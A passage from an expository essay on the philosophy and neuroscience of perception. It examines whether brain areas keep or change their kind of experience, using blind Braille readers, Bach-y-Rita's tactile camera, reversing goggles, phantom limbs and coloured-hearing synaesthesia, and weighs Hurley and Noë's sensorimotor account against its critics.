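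The more secure finding is that the pulses did not produce flashes in people blind from birth, either before or after training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that activity in the visual cortex is visual simply because of where it occurs. Before training, these people apparently had nothing to report, whereas we would expect someone who had a flash but didn't recognise it to report something odd and indescribable. The tingling is a less secure finding because it may not arise in the visual cortex.

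### Where the touch sensation arises

Knocking the elbow can cause tingling in the little finger because a nerve at the elbow carries a signal to the brain, which produces the experience. The visual cortex of a trained blind person might also just relay a signal. The pulse could start activity there that travels to the touch cortex, which then produces a feeling on the tongue as it always has. This would be a case of dominance in the touch cortex, and the visual cortex would have lost its usual expression without acquiring a new one.

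Most of the evidence fits this relay explanation as well as it fits deference. The tingling appeared only after training, but training could have strengthened the connections between the two areas. Stimulating different sites produced sensations in different places, but orderly connections would have the same effect. The woman who had the strokes kept her sense of touch when she lost her visual cortex, so her feeling of dots under her finger must have depended on other areas. She did lose the experience of dots arranged in a readable pattern, if that is a distinct experience, and stimulation may have disturbed something similar in the readers in Cohen's experiment who felt phantom dots. Perhaps the touch cortex produces the feeling of the dots and the visual cortex contributes their arrangement.

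Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by briefly suppressing the touch cortex and then stimulating the visual cortex. If the tingling disappeared, the relay explanation would be much more likely, but if it persisted, that would be good evidence that the visual cortex has a tactile expression of its own. Until someone does this experiment, Hurley and Noë's statement that the human cases leave no room for scepticism is too strong.

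### Blind people who see flashes

Some blind people have visual experiences when their visual cortex is active. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* reports on 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people who spent three months learning to identify geometric figures through a device that stimulates the skin. Seven of the blind participants spontaneously said they saw flashes of light that matched the touches. Scalp recordings showed activity over the visual cortex in those seven and in none of the other eleven blind participants. No sighted participant reported anything visual.

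This is what dominance predicts, since touch signals reached the visual cortex and produced an experience of light. How seriously this threatens the case for deference depends on whether the seven had ever been able to see. If they had, their visual cortex may have kept an expression it acquired before they went blind. Any who had been blind from birth would be a direct counterexample to the claim that the visual cortex defers to touch in such people.

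One patient who had suddenly gone blind began to see flashes when he or she heard sounds. The flashes always appeared straight ahead, even when the sound came from the side or from behind, and researchers could reproduce them with magnetic pulses to the visual cortex. The sound therefore determined when a flash occurred, but the flash did not have the sound's location or auditory character. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, a review, mentions a middle-aged blind man who had trouble reading Braille while he was having visual hallucinations and recovered the skill when they stopped. The review takes this as evidence that his visual cortex was helping him read. If so, the same region may have served touch while remaining able to produce visual experience. Hurley and Noë's scheme, in which an area has one expression, does not include this possibility.

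What blind people feel when their visual cortex is stimulated also matters for cortical visual implants, which stimulate the area through electrodes and aim to produce points of light that together form a crude image. Early recipients, who had once been able to see, reported flashes. The prospects are less clear for people blind from birth. The results with magnetic pulses suggest that they might feel nothing, or might feel tingling in whichever part of the body their visual cortex had come to serve. An implant could also test deference more precisely than a magnetic coil can, because an electrode activates a much smaller patch of cortex and the recipient can describe its effects repeatedly over months of use. If someone who had never seen reported light, that would be strong evidence that the visual cortex has a visual expression independent of past experience.

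### Does age explain the difference?

There is little evidence that the visual cortex dominates in people who go blind late. The obvious suggestion is that it does, and that it defers in people who go blind early, because each area has settled into its usual expression by adulthood. Cohen's group studied people who had lost their sight at about 14 or later, and found that their visual cortex was not active during Braille reading and that pulses to it did not disturb their reading. Hurley and Noë point out that these cases cannot show whether the cortex dominates or defers, because there is no sign that touch signals were reaching it.

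Sadato's eight readers probably provide little evidence about a visual cortex that grew up seeing. Four were blind from birth, and the other four, whom Sadato and colleagues classed as "later onset", lost their sight at 4, 5, 12 and 13. The primary visual cortex was active in both groups. But two of the later-onset group had had severely impaired sight since birth, and the listed causes of blindness suggest that they were the two who went blind at 12 and 13. If so, none of the eight had good sight beyond the age of five. Hurley and Noë themselves suggest stimulating the visual cortex of such readers, but Sadato and colleagues did not do this, so nobody knows what these eight would have felt.

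Their main objection is that the age explanation would be shallow even if correct. It would explain when the cortex defers, but not what it is about early blindness that allows activity in the visual cortex to feel like touch. They also mention people who, for as long as they can remember, have seen colours when they hear words, which looks like dominance despite an early start. If so, early rerouting might be necessary for deference but could not be sufficient.

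Brain connections also differ with the age at which people go blind. Pascual-Leone and colleagues describe a study in which repeated pulses to the touch cortex increased activity near the primary visual cortex in people blind from an early age, but not in people who went blind later or in sighted people. This helps to explain why touch signals reach the visual cortex mainly in the early-blind group. It doesn't explain why the resulting activity should feel like touch, so Hurley and Noë's question remains if the visual cortex really has changed its expression.

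If the relay explanation is right, however, most of the question goes away. Pulses to the visual cortex would cause tingling only in people whose visual cortex has strong connections to the touch cortex, and age would matter because it affects those connections. We would still need to explain the missing flashes. Perhaps a visual cortex that has never received signals from the eyes does not develop the circuits that seeing requires.

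### New connections or old ones

Researchers also disagree about how touch signals get to the visual cortex. New pathways may grow in a brain deprived of sight. Alternatively, the pathways may exist in everyone, but signals from the eyes normally drown out the signals they carry. Researchers call this second explanation unmasking, and Kupers and colleagues favour it in their 2011 review. They point out that in normal monkeys, fibres run from auditory and parietal areas to the primary visual cortex, and that no study had found new tracts in people blind from birth. They also argue that a week of training with the tongue device is too short for new connections to form. But their participants had been blind all their lives, so new connections could have grown in childhood, and the training might only have put them to use.

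Sighted volunteers provide a cleaner test. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, people wore a blindfold for five days while learning Braille. On the fifth day, pulses to the visual cortex made them worse at telling Braille characters apart, but did not impair people who had learned without a blindfold. A day after the blindfold came off, the pulses no longer had any effect and the extra activity in the visual cortex had gone, although the volunteers had kept their new skill. Pathways between distant areas are unlikely to grow in five days and disappear in one. Pascual-Leone and colleagues accept unmasking as the first stage but think a second may follow, in which long and early blindness leads to new connections that build on the old ones.

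An old connection could serve a new purpose, so whether the visual cortex takes on a new *function* is a separate question. In some areas the function seems to stay the same while the input changes. One region of the visual cortex responds to motion. According to Kupers and colleagues, the front part of this region also responds in sighted people to patterns moving across the fingertips, and pulses to that part make them worse at detecting changes in the speed of rotation by touch. In people blind from an early age, the whole region responds to motion on the skin. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports a similar result for reading in nine sighted adults, who could read between 3 and 17 words a minute by touch after a Braille course. Pulses to the visual word form area, which sighted people use to recognise print, reduced their accuracy with Braille words. These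 findings fit Makin and Krakauer's argument that the cortex draws on abilities it already had, which they make about both blindness and the ferrets. The findings also suggest that detecting motion or recognising words is not what makes an experience visual, since the same areas perform these tasks for touch.

Language is harder to describe as an old function of the primary visual cortex. In blind people, the area becomes active when they think of a verb to go with a noun or recall a list of abstract words, and magnetic pulses to the visual cortex increase their errors in the verb task. People with more activity there remembered more words in the recall task. That task involved no touch or sound, so there was no sensory input to determine what the activity felt like. Presumably people recalling a list of words do not feel tingling in their fingers. Activity in a blind person's visual cortex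 therefore cannot feel like touch merely because the area now processes touch. The tingling must depend on something more specific, such as the pattern of the activity or the other areas it reaches.

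## Seeing with the skin: the tactile camera and the sensorimotor account

In rewired ferrets and blind Braille readers, signals reach parts of the brain they normally would not. In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco built a device that changes what stimulates the nerves without altering the nerves themselves. It turns the picture from a television camera into vibrations on a person's back. People who trained with it came to perceive objects in front of the camera. Hurley and Noë make this case central to their theory of how seeing differs from touching.

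### From the camera to the back

The participant sat in a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, set 12 millimetres apart in a 20-by-20 grid. A camera with a zoom lens stood on a tripod, and the participant aimed it by turning two wheels. Each vibrator corresponded to one spot in the camera's picture and vibrated whenever that spot was bright. It was either on or off, so the device conveyed neither colour nor shades of grey. A white cup on a dark table became a cup-shaped patch of vibration, which slid across the participant's back as the camera turned.

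*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) described tests on 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people. Almost at once, participants could move the camera to centre the image of a white disc on their backs and say which way a stripe was moving. Seven people blind from birth each trained for over 40 hours and learned to recognise about 25 objects, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify at first, but by the fifth attempt they often needed less than ten seconds. Later objects took less time to learn than earlier ones.

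The experienced participants could describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when those in front partly hid those behind. The camera looked down at an angle, so objects farther back appeared higher on the grid, and participants used this to judge distance. One participant, a psychologist, had taught students for years that an object takes up more of the view as it gets closer, but he first experienced this when someone moved an object towards the camera and he felt the patch on his back grow. Some participants ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image, which suggests that they perceived something approaching and were not just startled by a burst of vibration on their backs.

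According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who train with substitution devices can recognise objects they did not train on, and can cope when the device is moved to a different place on the body. Users are therefore unlikely to be merely memorising which vibrations go with which object.

### Moving the camera

Participants did much better when they controlled the camera. In one experiment they had to say whether a shape was a circle, a square or a triangle. With a fixed camera and no feedback, their accuracy was still close to chance after 60 trials. With feedback after mistakes, they reached 60% accuracy in 54 trials. When they also controlled the camera, they reached 100% in the same number of trials and answered in a second or less.

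A later experiment led White and colleagues to revise their initial conclusion that people could recognise few if any shapes with a fixed camera. Six experienced blind participants judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, as did six sighted people who saw the same pattern on a screen. Together, the two groups made one error in 480 judgements, and neither moved the camera much. Movement mattered more for depth. When a checkerboard tilted away from the camera, the blind participants could easily tell whether it tilted vertically or sideways, but they all had to move the camera repeatedly to find out which edge was nearer. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% for sighted people looking at the screen.

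Control of the camera also seemed to affect the experience. With a fixed camera, participants described feelings on their backs. When they moved it themselves, they described objects in front of them, an effect psychologists call distal attribution. Active Archives' *A vision substitution system* reproduces parts of the team's 1969 report, in which trained blind participants said without prompting that the information seemed to come from in front of the camera. According to *Sensory Substitution is Substitution*, some users say they no longer feel the vibrations. White and colleagues do not say how many participants described external objects, so the evidence that movement affects experience is weaker than the evidence that it affects recognition.

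They proposed that people attribute a changing pattern of stimulation to a stable outside world when the changes match their own movements of the sensor. Otherwise, people should think the world is distorted or the cause lies within themselves. An afterimage, for example, moves with the eyes and does not seem to belong to the scene.

### A new route outside the body

Hurley and Noë's account of the device depends on what they call external rerouting, in which information about objects arrives through a different sense organ. Normally a cup across the room affects the eyes, and the skin responds only when the cup touches it. The camera and vibrators let the distant cup affect the skin. The nerves from the back still lead to the touch cortex.

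Hurley and Noë count this as deference, although no brain area has received signals from a new organ. They think that activity in the touch cortex used to produce only feelings of touch and now produces something like sight. If so, neither the location of the activity nor the source of the signals can explain the change, because the touch cortex is still receiving signals from the skin. The relation between the skin and the objects that affect it, however, has changed.

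The nerves may not play the same role in every user, however. Kiverstein and Farina, in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, describe brain scans of people who used the tongue version of the device to judge which way up a letter T was. The task activated large parts of the visual cortex in people who had gone blind early, but none of it in sighted people. Blind users may therefore combine external rerouting with the neural rerouting found in Braille readers. Sighted users avoid this complication, and White and colleagues found that they learned about as well as blind users. But sighted users can also imagine what the objects look like, so a vision-like experience in a sighted user could be a visual memory.

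### The dynamic sensorimotor hypothesis

Hurley and Noë think the experience changes because the vibrations start to follow the sensorimotor contingencies typical of sight. As the user of a head-mounted camera approaches an object, its image on the skin expands. When the user turns left, the image moves right. Walking around the object brings its hidden sides into view, and a nearer object can block it. In ordinary touch, by contrast, a cup does not feel larger when the person holding it leans towards it, and a book in front of the cup does not stop them from feeling it.

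According to the dynamic sensorimotor hypothesis, perceiving involves practical knowledge of how movement changes sensory stimulation. This knowledge is like a cyclist's knowledge of how to balance, which the cyclist may not be able to put into words. On this view, seeing and hearing feel different because they involve different ways of exploring the world. A brain area therefore matters for its part in a loop, in which movement changes stimulation, stimulation changes brain activity, and that activity guides further movement.

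Hurley and Noë regard deference as normal and dominance as the exception. They expect deference under two conditions. The two kinds of experience must normally depend on different patterns of contingencies, and the rerouting must change one pattern into the other in a regular way. The perceiver must also be able to explore the new pattern and learn how it relates to the old one. The second condition fails if the perceiver is passive. If movement hardly affects the new input, the first fails, and the resulting brain activity "dangles", cut off from the usual loops. In either case they expect dominance, which is how they explain why some amputees feel touch on a missing arm.

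The tactile camera meets both conditions if the user controls it, and the ferrets and Braille readers also explored the world actively. Hurley and Noë wondered whether a magnetic pulse to a Braille reader's visual cortex would still produce a touch sensation when the person was not reading. Kupers's laboratory later found that it did in some readers. These readers were not exploring anything during the pulse, so defenders of the hypothesis have to attribute the area's tactile expression to earlier practice. They can do so, but they then need to explain how past movement changes the brain, and someone who thinks the brain determines experience could accept the same explanation.

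Hurley and Noë's main argument for the hypothesis is that it closes the intermodal gap by explaining why an experience is like seeing rather than hearing. Knowing which brain area is active doesn't explain this. In seeing, things look larger as we get closer, shift as we turn our heads and disappear behind other things. Hurley and Noë think that once people learn this, it makes sense to them that perceiving in this way is like seeing, and they stop asking why.

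The sensorimotor account is convincing for the spatial side of sight. It explains why an experience in which nearer things hide farther ones is more like seeing a room than hearing one. It is less complete for the rest of sight. Someone could know all the rules that govern the tactile camera and still wonder whether a cup felt through the back looks like anything to the user.

Kiverstein and Farina report a different objection by the philosopher Andy Clark. He thinks contingencies might help to classify experiences without being part of the machinery that produces them. On his view, the brain alone could produce an experience, even if the best description of that experience mentions the body and its surroundings. This objection would not refute Hurley and Noë's claim about the intermodal gap, since they accept that experience may depend wholly on the brain.

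### Goggles that swap left and right

Reversing goggles are their second example of external rerouting, this time within a single sense. In 1962 James Taylor described someone who wore goggles that swapped left and right. At first the right hand looked as if it were on the left, and the world seemed to swing around when the head turned. After much practice, a ghostly second image of an object appeared in the object's true position, and eventually things looked to be where they really were. The change depended on what the wearer had practised. After a lot of cycling, buildings looked the right way round while the writing on their signs was still reversed. Hurley and Noë conclude that the wearer had learned new contingencies and that vision had changed accordingly.

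The psychologist Charles Harris thought that the sense of bodily position had changed instead. On his view, the right hand still looks as if it is on the left and comes to feel as if it is there too. The reversed view merely becomes familiar, as mirror writing does with practice. Hurley and Noë reply that someone in this state might put a wedding ring on the wrong hand. To explain why the wearer makes no such mistakes, Harris needs a second illusion that cancels the first. The wearer would then have the same practical abilities as on Taylor's account, and Hurley and Noë predict that the experience would be the same too. They admit that this would be hard to verify, and the prediction will persuade only those who already find their hypothesis plausible.

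Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, sides with Harris. He points out that people become expert at combing their hair in a mirror, but their reflection still appears in front of them. He also cites studies suggesting that adaptation to distorting lenses changes brain areas concerned with the body, but not the visual cortex. Hurley and Noë think that Harris cannot easily explain the ghostly second image. Prinz suggests that it comes from the wearer's mistaken expectations about what will happen next, which produce mental images alongside the real view.

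Prinz's more general objection, which applies even if Taylor was right, is that learning to move differently might *cause* vision to change without being part of what vision is. Watching a speaker's lips can change which syllable people hear, but nobody concludes that hearing consists partly of visual skills.

### Blinking, turning and walking forward

O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) present a bolder version of the theory in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*. They hold that having a sensation means exercising a skill and knowing that one is exercising it. Feeling that a sponge is soft, for example, means knowing in practice that it will yield to a squeeze. The perceiver need not be moving at the time, but must know how moving would change the input. The authors also use this idea to explain dreams, in which people wrongly assume that moving would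 change what they see.

O'Regan and colleagues also apply the theory to differences within a sense. Light from a coloured surface affects the eye differently as the gaze moves across the surface, because the retina's pigment and colour-sensitive cells are unevenly distributed. The light also changes as the viewer moves relative to the sun or a lamp. They suggest that red and blue feel different because these changes follow different rules for each colour.

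They also try to explain why sensations, unlike thoughts, feel sensory at all. Moving the body systematically changes sensory input, and sudden changes in that input grab attention. Thoughts and memories have neither feature. This explanation goes beyond Hurley and Noë, who leave aside the question of why there is any experience.

The theory predicts that if the quality of sight comes from its contingencies rather than from the eyes or any particular brain circuit, touch input with the same contingencies should produce visual experience, provided the brain can learn them. The more contingencies the touch input shares with sight, the more visual the experience should be. O'Regan and colleagues list four actions that affect seeing and hearing differently, and the tactile camera's design allows it to be compared with both senses.

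| Action | Seeing | Hearing | Tactile camera worn on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blink | large change | no change | no change |
| Move the eyes | the view shifts | no change | no change |
| Turn the head | the view shifts | the difference between the ears changes | the pattern shifts across the skin |
| Move forward | the view expands | the sound gets louder | the pattern expands |

The device matches sight for movements of the head and body, but not for movements of the eyes. The original version was a worse match, because the camera stood on a tripod while the participant sat in a fixed chair. If the prediction is right, the experience should be only partly visual. O'Regan and colleagues point out that nobody had yet systematically worked out which contingencies such devices provide. Without that work, almost any report from users could fit the theory, since a weak visual experience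 could be attributed to an imperfect match.

### Do users only feel touch?

Bach-y-Rita thought that people see with their brains and not their eyes. He argues in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that in normal sight the image gets no farther than the retina, where it becomes pulses in the optic nerve. If the brain can recover the image from those pulses, it might also recover it from pulses that start in the skin. He reports that blind users could catch a ball rolling across a table, and that some philosophers considered this real vision. But the brain's ability to use the information does not settle whether the user has a visual experience.

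Block disagreed in a short 2003 note, arguing that users perceive space through tactile sensations. On this view, the device extends touch to objects beyond the skin. Prinz also thinks touch can do this without becoming sight. A person who taps an object with a cane feels its shape and texture, and a driver feels the surface of the road through the car. Prinz thinks users probably feel vibrations and make quick, automatic inferences about where things are. He compares them with someone who hears a smoke alarm and knows there is smoke without smelling it.

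The cane is a better comparison than the smoke alarm. The alarm signals that smoke is present but not what shape it has, and its sound doesn't change in an orderly way as the listener moves around the smoke. Moving a cane produces a constantly changing pattern of pressure that the user perceives as an object beyond the hand. Yet using a cane still seems to be a case of touch. If so, perceiving things at a distance through the skin isn't enough to make the experience visual.

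Prinz also questions what testimony could show. Someone who used to see might have visual memories while using the device. Someone blind from birth could not recognise a visual experience as visual, so their claim to have had one would be little evidence. Both points have some merit, but together they rule out everyone's reports. Users can still say whether the experience has particular features of sight, such as one thing partly hiding another, without classifying it as visual.

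Hurley and Noë's more cautious claim relies on such features. They accept that trained users may still feel the vibrations if they attend to them, but maintain that the experience is *like* vision in its structure. Kiverstein and Farina likewise hold that everyone who uses the tongue device has tactile sensations, but that trained users' perceptual experience is not merely tactile. These claims are compatible with much of what Block and Prinz say. The two sides still disagree about whether the user's awareness of objects in front of them is an experience with a visual character or a judgement that accompanies an experience of touch.

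### Seven tests for a sense

Erik Myin had worked on the sensorimotor theory with O'Regan and Noë. In 2009 he and Malika Auvray asked which sense people are using when they perceive with these devices. They applied Grice's four criteria and three that later philosophers and psychologists had proposed. The three are whether the person behaves as a seeing person would, what the organ evolved or developed to do (called dedication), and whether the contingencies match those of vision. The criteria give different answers for the tactile camera.

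| Criterion | Result for the tactile camera |
|---|---|
| Organ | touch, since the skin responds |
| Stimulus | light at the camera, vibration at the skin |
| Properties perceived | shape and position at a distance, as in sight, but no colour |
| Character of the experience | disputed |
| Behaviour | like sight in many tasks, but slower and less accurate |
| Dedication | touch, since skin did not evolve to detect distant scenes |
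| Sensorimotor contingencies | like sight for the head and body, but not for the eyes |

Auvray and Myin accept that several criteria may seem to favour counting the experience as sight, but they do not think it is equivalent to sight or any other existing sense. They compare the devices to pen and paper or a calculator, which let people do things they could not do before. They think training transforms perception into something new, an idea that has also attracted researchers working with devices that turn images into sound.

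The criteria are for classification, and agreement among them would not have closed the intermodal gap, because an experience could count as visual on six of them and still feel tactile. The results do show that "visual" covers several features that can occur separately, so it may be a mistake to expect a single answer about the device.

### Does the user need to learn the contingencies?

Hurley and Noë take the importance of moving the camera as support for their hypothesis. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, offers another explanation. He treats perception as a search for the most likely cause of a stimulus. The usual cause of vibration on the back is something touching the back, and nothing in a passive user's experience counts against that cause. A user who turns the camera has evidence that the cause is elsewhere, because the vibrations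 change, which would not normally happen if an object were pressing on the skin.

Users who control the camera also know where it is pointing. The pattern on the skin contains clues to how objects are arranged in front of the camera, such as their relative size and height in the picture, but users need to know the camera's position to work out where the objects are in relation to their own bodies. When they move the camera themselves, they get this information from their muscles and joints and from the brain's commands to move. Briscoe argues that a passive user could in principle get the same information another way, and that it would work just as well.

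A much simpler device provides some support for this. In 2010 Siegle and Warren attached a light sensor to each participant's index finger and a single vibrating motor to their back. The motor ran only while the finger pointed at a light. Participants learned to judge how far away the light was, along a track just under two metres long, by sweeping an arm. Siegle and Warren suggest participants located the light by combining the vibration with the felt direction of the arm, much as a surveyor locates a tree by sighting it from two places. They do not think participants needed to learn the contingencies.

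Briscoe finds a parallel in prisms that shift the view to one side. In an influential series of experiments from 1958 onwards, people adapted to the prisms only if they moved their own hand while watching it. Later researchers found that people also adapted when somebody else moved the hand, and even when it stayed still, if the conflict between its seen and felt positions was obvious enough. If adapting to prisms requires information rather than movement, perhaps learning to use the tactile camera does too.

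The two explanations are closer than Briscoe suggests. A user who notices that turning the camera changes the vibrations already knows something about how sensory input depends on movement. But Briscoe treats this knowledge as evidence about where the stimulation comes from, whereas Hurley and Noë think using it is part of having a vision-like experience. An experiment in which someone else moves the camera while the user's hand rests on it could help decide between them, because the user would know where the camera was pointing without controlling it. If objects still seemed to be out in front, this would support Briscoe's view that control is useful only for the information it provides.

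Even if Briscoe is right, he has explained only why objects seem to be at a distance, which is just part of what makes seeing different from touching. Sounds also seem to come from a distance, but hearing them is not a visual experience.

### A partly visual structure

The tactile camera separates features that normally occur together. The signals come from the skin and, at least in sighted users, go to the touch cortex without detectable activity in the visual cortex. Both the source of the input and the cortical area it reaches therefore suggest that the experience should be one of touch. But the stimulation changes with movement largely as it does in sight, and users perceive objects arranged as in a visual scene, with some behind others and distant ones appearing smaller.

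The device conveys so little that it is unclear how visual this structure could become. Touch can already detect position, shape and size. The camera adds perspective, but not the similarities and differences among colours that make up much of the structure of sight. If users feel only touch, a structuralist can reply that too much of the visual structure was missing. That reply would be much harder to make if users still felt only touch with a device that also conveyed the colour relations through the skin.

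## Phantom limbs and coloured hearing: when the usual feeling persists

Hurley and Noë describe two cases of dominance, in which a brain area keeps producing its usual kind of experience despite a new input, though they treat dominance as the exception. Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm, and some people see colours when they hear words. If these are cases of dominance, as they appear to be, cortical location matters more than the evidence so far suggests.

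### A touch on the face felt in a missing hand

Most people who lose an arm still feel it, often as itching, tingling or numbness. In the 1990s the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran described amputees who felt something in this phantom arm when he touched their faces. Neighbouring points on the face often corresponded to neighbouring fingers, and hot water on the face could make the missing hand feel warm.

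Ramachandran's explanation relies on the map of the body in the touch cortex, where the hand's area lies next to the face's. After an amputation, the hand's area no longer receives signals from the hand. On his account, signals from the face spread into it, so a touch on the cheek activates both areas and the person feels it on both the cheek and the missing hand. The idea came from experiments on monkeys in which the hand's area responded to touches on the chin long after the arm had lost its nerve supply.

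Hurley and Noë count this as dominance because the arm's area still produces the feeling of a touch on the arm. But the feeling is one of touch either way, and both areas are in the touch cortex. Even a perfect example would show only that cortical location determines where on the body a touch seems to be. It would bear on the difference between touch and hearing only indirectly, by making it more plausible that brain areas in general keep producing their usual feelings.

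Hurley and Noë acknowledge that the phenomenon can begin within a day of the amputation, probably too soon for new nerve fibres to grow, and that the match between points on the face and points on the phantom can become disorganised over time. *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination* reports that only eight of 19 arm amputees felt a brush on the face somewhere in the phantom. One of the eight was born without the limb. Hurley and Noë had wondered whether such people feel these touches, because dominance after such an early change would count against explaining deference by age. One person cannot settle this, and a later experiment gives reason to doubt participants' reports.

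### The effect of expectation

If an experimenter keeps touching an amputee's face and then asks about the missing hand, the amputee can easily guess which answer would be interesting. In *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation*, Amoruso, Terhune and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such expectations by giving everyone the same one. They taped small vibrating motors to ten places on the bodies of 18 amputees, 19 people born with one hand and 22 people with two hands. They told participants, falsely, that some vibrations would stimulate a newly discovered kind of nerve fibre and might also be felt elsewhere, most often in the hands. A red circle on a screen meant that the coming vibration was supposedly likely to be felt elsewhere, and a grey circle meant that it was not.

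All three groups reported extra sensations in their hands about equally often, and all did so more often after a red circle. Some people born with one hand reported sensations in the hand they had never had. Amoruso and colleagues suspect that these participants were largely going along with what the experiment seemed to require.

Suggestion alone can therefore produce such reports, but it may not explain all of them. When the vibration was on the face, amputees reported sensations in the phantom hand slightly more often than in the intact one. The difference was borderline, and the experiment may have been too small to show whether amputees differ from other people in this respect. One amputee showed the pattern Ramachandran described, but in that person's brain scans, activity for the face and activity for the phantom hand were not unusually similar.

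### The body map before and after amputation

Makin and Krakauer also reject the idea that the face takes over the hand's area. Signals from the hand and the face normally pass through separate relays in the brainstem. In monkeys that had lost sensation in an arm, the hand's area stopped responding to the face when researchers inactivated the hand's relay, but not when they inactivated the face's area of cortex. Signals from the face must have been entering the hand's usual pathway in the brainstem, so the response didn't require new connections between the two cortical areas.

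This is a good objection to cortical reorganisation, but not to dominance. Hurley and Noë's argument requires only that signals from the face reach the hand's area, by any route, and are felt in the hand. Makin and Krakauer's other claim, that studies of human amputees have found no compelling evidence of face activity in the hand's area, is more damaging to that argument.

Most of those studies compared amputees with other people, so they couldn't show whether anyone's map had changed. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, followed the same people through the operation. Over seven years they recruited 18 candidates, three of whom completed the study. They scanned each participant twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one participant at 18 months and a different one at five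 years. For comparison, they scanned 16 people with both arms on the same six-month schedule.

In the scanner, participants moved individual fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation they tried to move the phantom fingers. These were real attempts, since muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted and the cortex was activated in a way that it was not by imagined movements. The hand's area responded much as it had before. Schone and colleagues trained a program on the early scans to tell the fingers apart, then tested it on the final ones. It identified the phantom fingers correctly about 90% of the time in two participants and 67% of the time in the third, who already had poor control of the hand before losing it. Activity from the lips had not spread into the hand's area in any of them.

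Three people is a small sample, but scanning each of them before and after amputation makes the result more convincing. A more serious limitation is that participants moved their lips but nobody touched their cheeks, so a weak response to touch alone could have gone undetected. Tamar Makin co-wrote both this study and the one on expectation, so much of the case against Ramachandran's account comes from one group of collaborators.

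### Dominance without a takeover

If signals from the face never reach the hand's area, nothing has been rerouted, and the amputees are an example of neither dominance nor deference. Some may still feel a touch on the face in the phantom hand, but that feeling would need another explanation.

There is better evidence that the hand's area keeps its usual expression when the hand is gone. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, found separate areas for the missing fingers decades after amputation. Makin and Krakauer also describe a person paralysed in all four limbs, with electrodes in the touch cortex. Stimulating the hand's area produced feelings only in the hand, which had lost its sensation.

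The paralysed person is closer to a real case of dominance than the amputees are, because the activity had an abnormal cause but produced the usual feeling. But no other part of the body had begun to supply the area with signals, so it had no new input to defer to. The area had also presumably served a working hand for years. In people blind from birth, by contrast, the visual cortex has never had its usual input, and magnetic pulses to it produced no flashes. These results would make sense if an area acquires its expression through early use and then keeps it, even without its normal input. They don't show what would happen if a new input arrived later.

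### Colours from words

In synaesthesia, a stimulus automatically brings on an additional experience, most often of colour. In coloured hearing, for example, the spoken word "Wednesday" might always come with an experience of yellow. The pairings are arbitrary and involuntary, and they differ from person to person. Gray (2000), in *Synaesthesia*, distinguishes coloured hearing from hearing colours. He argues that synaesthetes hear the word and have a colour experience as well, but that even they do not hear colours.

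Hurley and Noë suggest that in coloured hearing, signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex as usual but also activate a part of the visual cortex involved in seeing colour. The person then experiences colour, so this area still produces visual experience even though its input comes from the ears. This is the only case of dominance between senses that they propose.

A sighted synaesthete's colour area still receives signals from the eyes, whereas the ferrets' auditory cortex and the blind readers' visual cortex had lost most or all of their usual input. This continuing input alone might keep the colour area's expression visual. Synaesthesia might therefore show only that an additional input doesn't displace the normal one.

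Some evidence suggests that the colours are perceptual. Ramachandran showed people a display of 2s and 5s drawn as mirror images of each other, with the 5s arranged in a pattern. Synaesthetes who saw the two numbers in different colours spotted the pattern at once, while other people did not. Ramachandran and Hubbard, in *Synaesthesia*, concluded that the condition is perceptual and does not come from childhood memories. But Hupé and Dojat (2015), in *A critical review of the neuroimaging literature on synesthesia*, report that several later studies failed to find that synaesthetes were better at such tasks.

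### Is the colour area active?

For the case to count as dominance, the colour area must be active when the synaesthete hears a word. Hurley and Noë rely on a 2002 study by Nunn and colleagues, who scanned synaesthetes as they listened to words and to tones. Words activated part of the left visual cortex more than tones did, and coloured patterns activated about the same area in people without synaesthesia. Science News' *When brains wring colors from words* reports a theory by Jeffrey Gray, one of the researchers, and his colleagues that a genetic mutation may lead to an unusually direct connection between hearing and vision early in life.

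Hupé and Dojat point out two weaknesses in the study. The researchers did not report a statistical comparison of synaesthetes with other people. And when they showed coloured patterns to six synaesthetes, they found no significant activity in the area that had responded to words. If that area doesn't respond to real colours in synaesthetes, it is hard to argue that the area has kept its usual expression. Another study, of eight synaesthetes, found that the areas that responded to coloured patterns did not overlap with those that responded to words.

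Other studies of coloured hearing have not confirmed the result either. *The physiology of coloured hearing* (1995) had already compared six women who had coloured hearing with six who did not, all blindfolded. Hupé and Dojat report that the two groups did not differ at the location of V4, an area associated with colour. Gaschler-Markefski, Szycik and colleagues compared six synaesthetes with seven other people and found no stronger response to words in the synaesthetes' visual cortex. Studies this small could miss a real effect. But Hupé and Dojat reviewed 25 studies of various kinds of synaesthesia, some with larger groups, and found no clear sign of synaesthetic colours in the brain.

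The question is still open. *Gray Bananas and a Red Letter A* attributes some of the failures to demanding tasks in the scanner and others to how the researchers analysed their data. Averaging across synaesthetes could also hide an effect, because some see the colour out in the world and others only in the mind's eye. But researchers who have looked for a difference in colour areas between these two groups have not found one.

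A more direct test relies on brain cells tending to respond less to a repeated stimulus. If the letter A looks red to someone, and that red depends on the same cells as real red, then seeing an A should weaken the response to a red square shown just afterwards. Van Leeuwen, Petersson and Hagoort (2010), in *Synaesthetic Colour in the Brain*, ran this test on 19 synaesthetes and found no such weakening in colour areas, and a second group of researchers got the same result. The test used letters rather than spoken words, but the result counts against the general idea that synaesthetic and real colours depend on the same cells.

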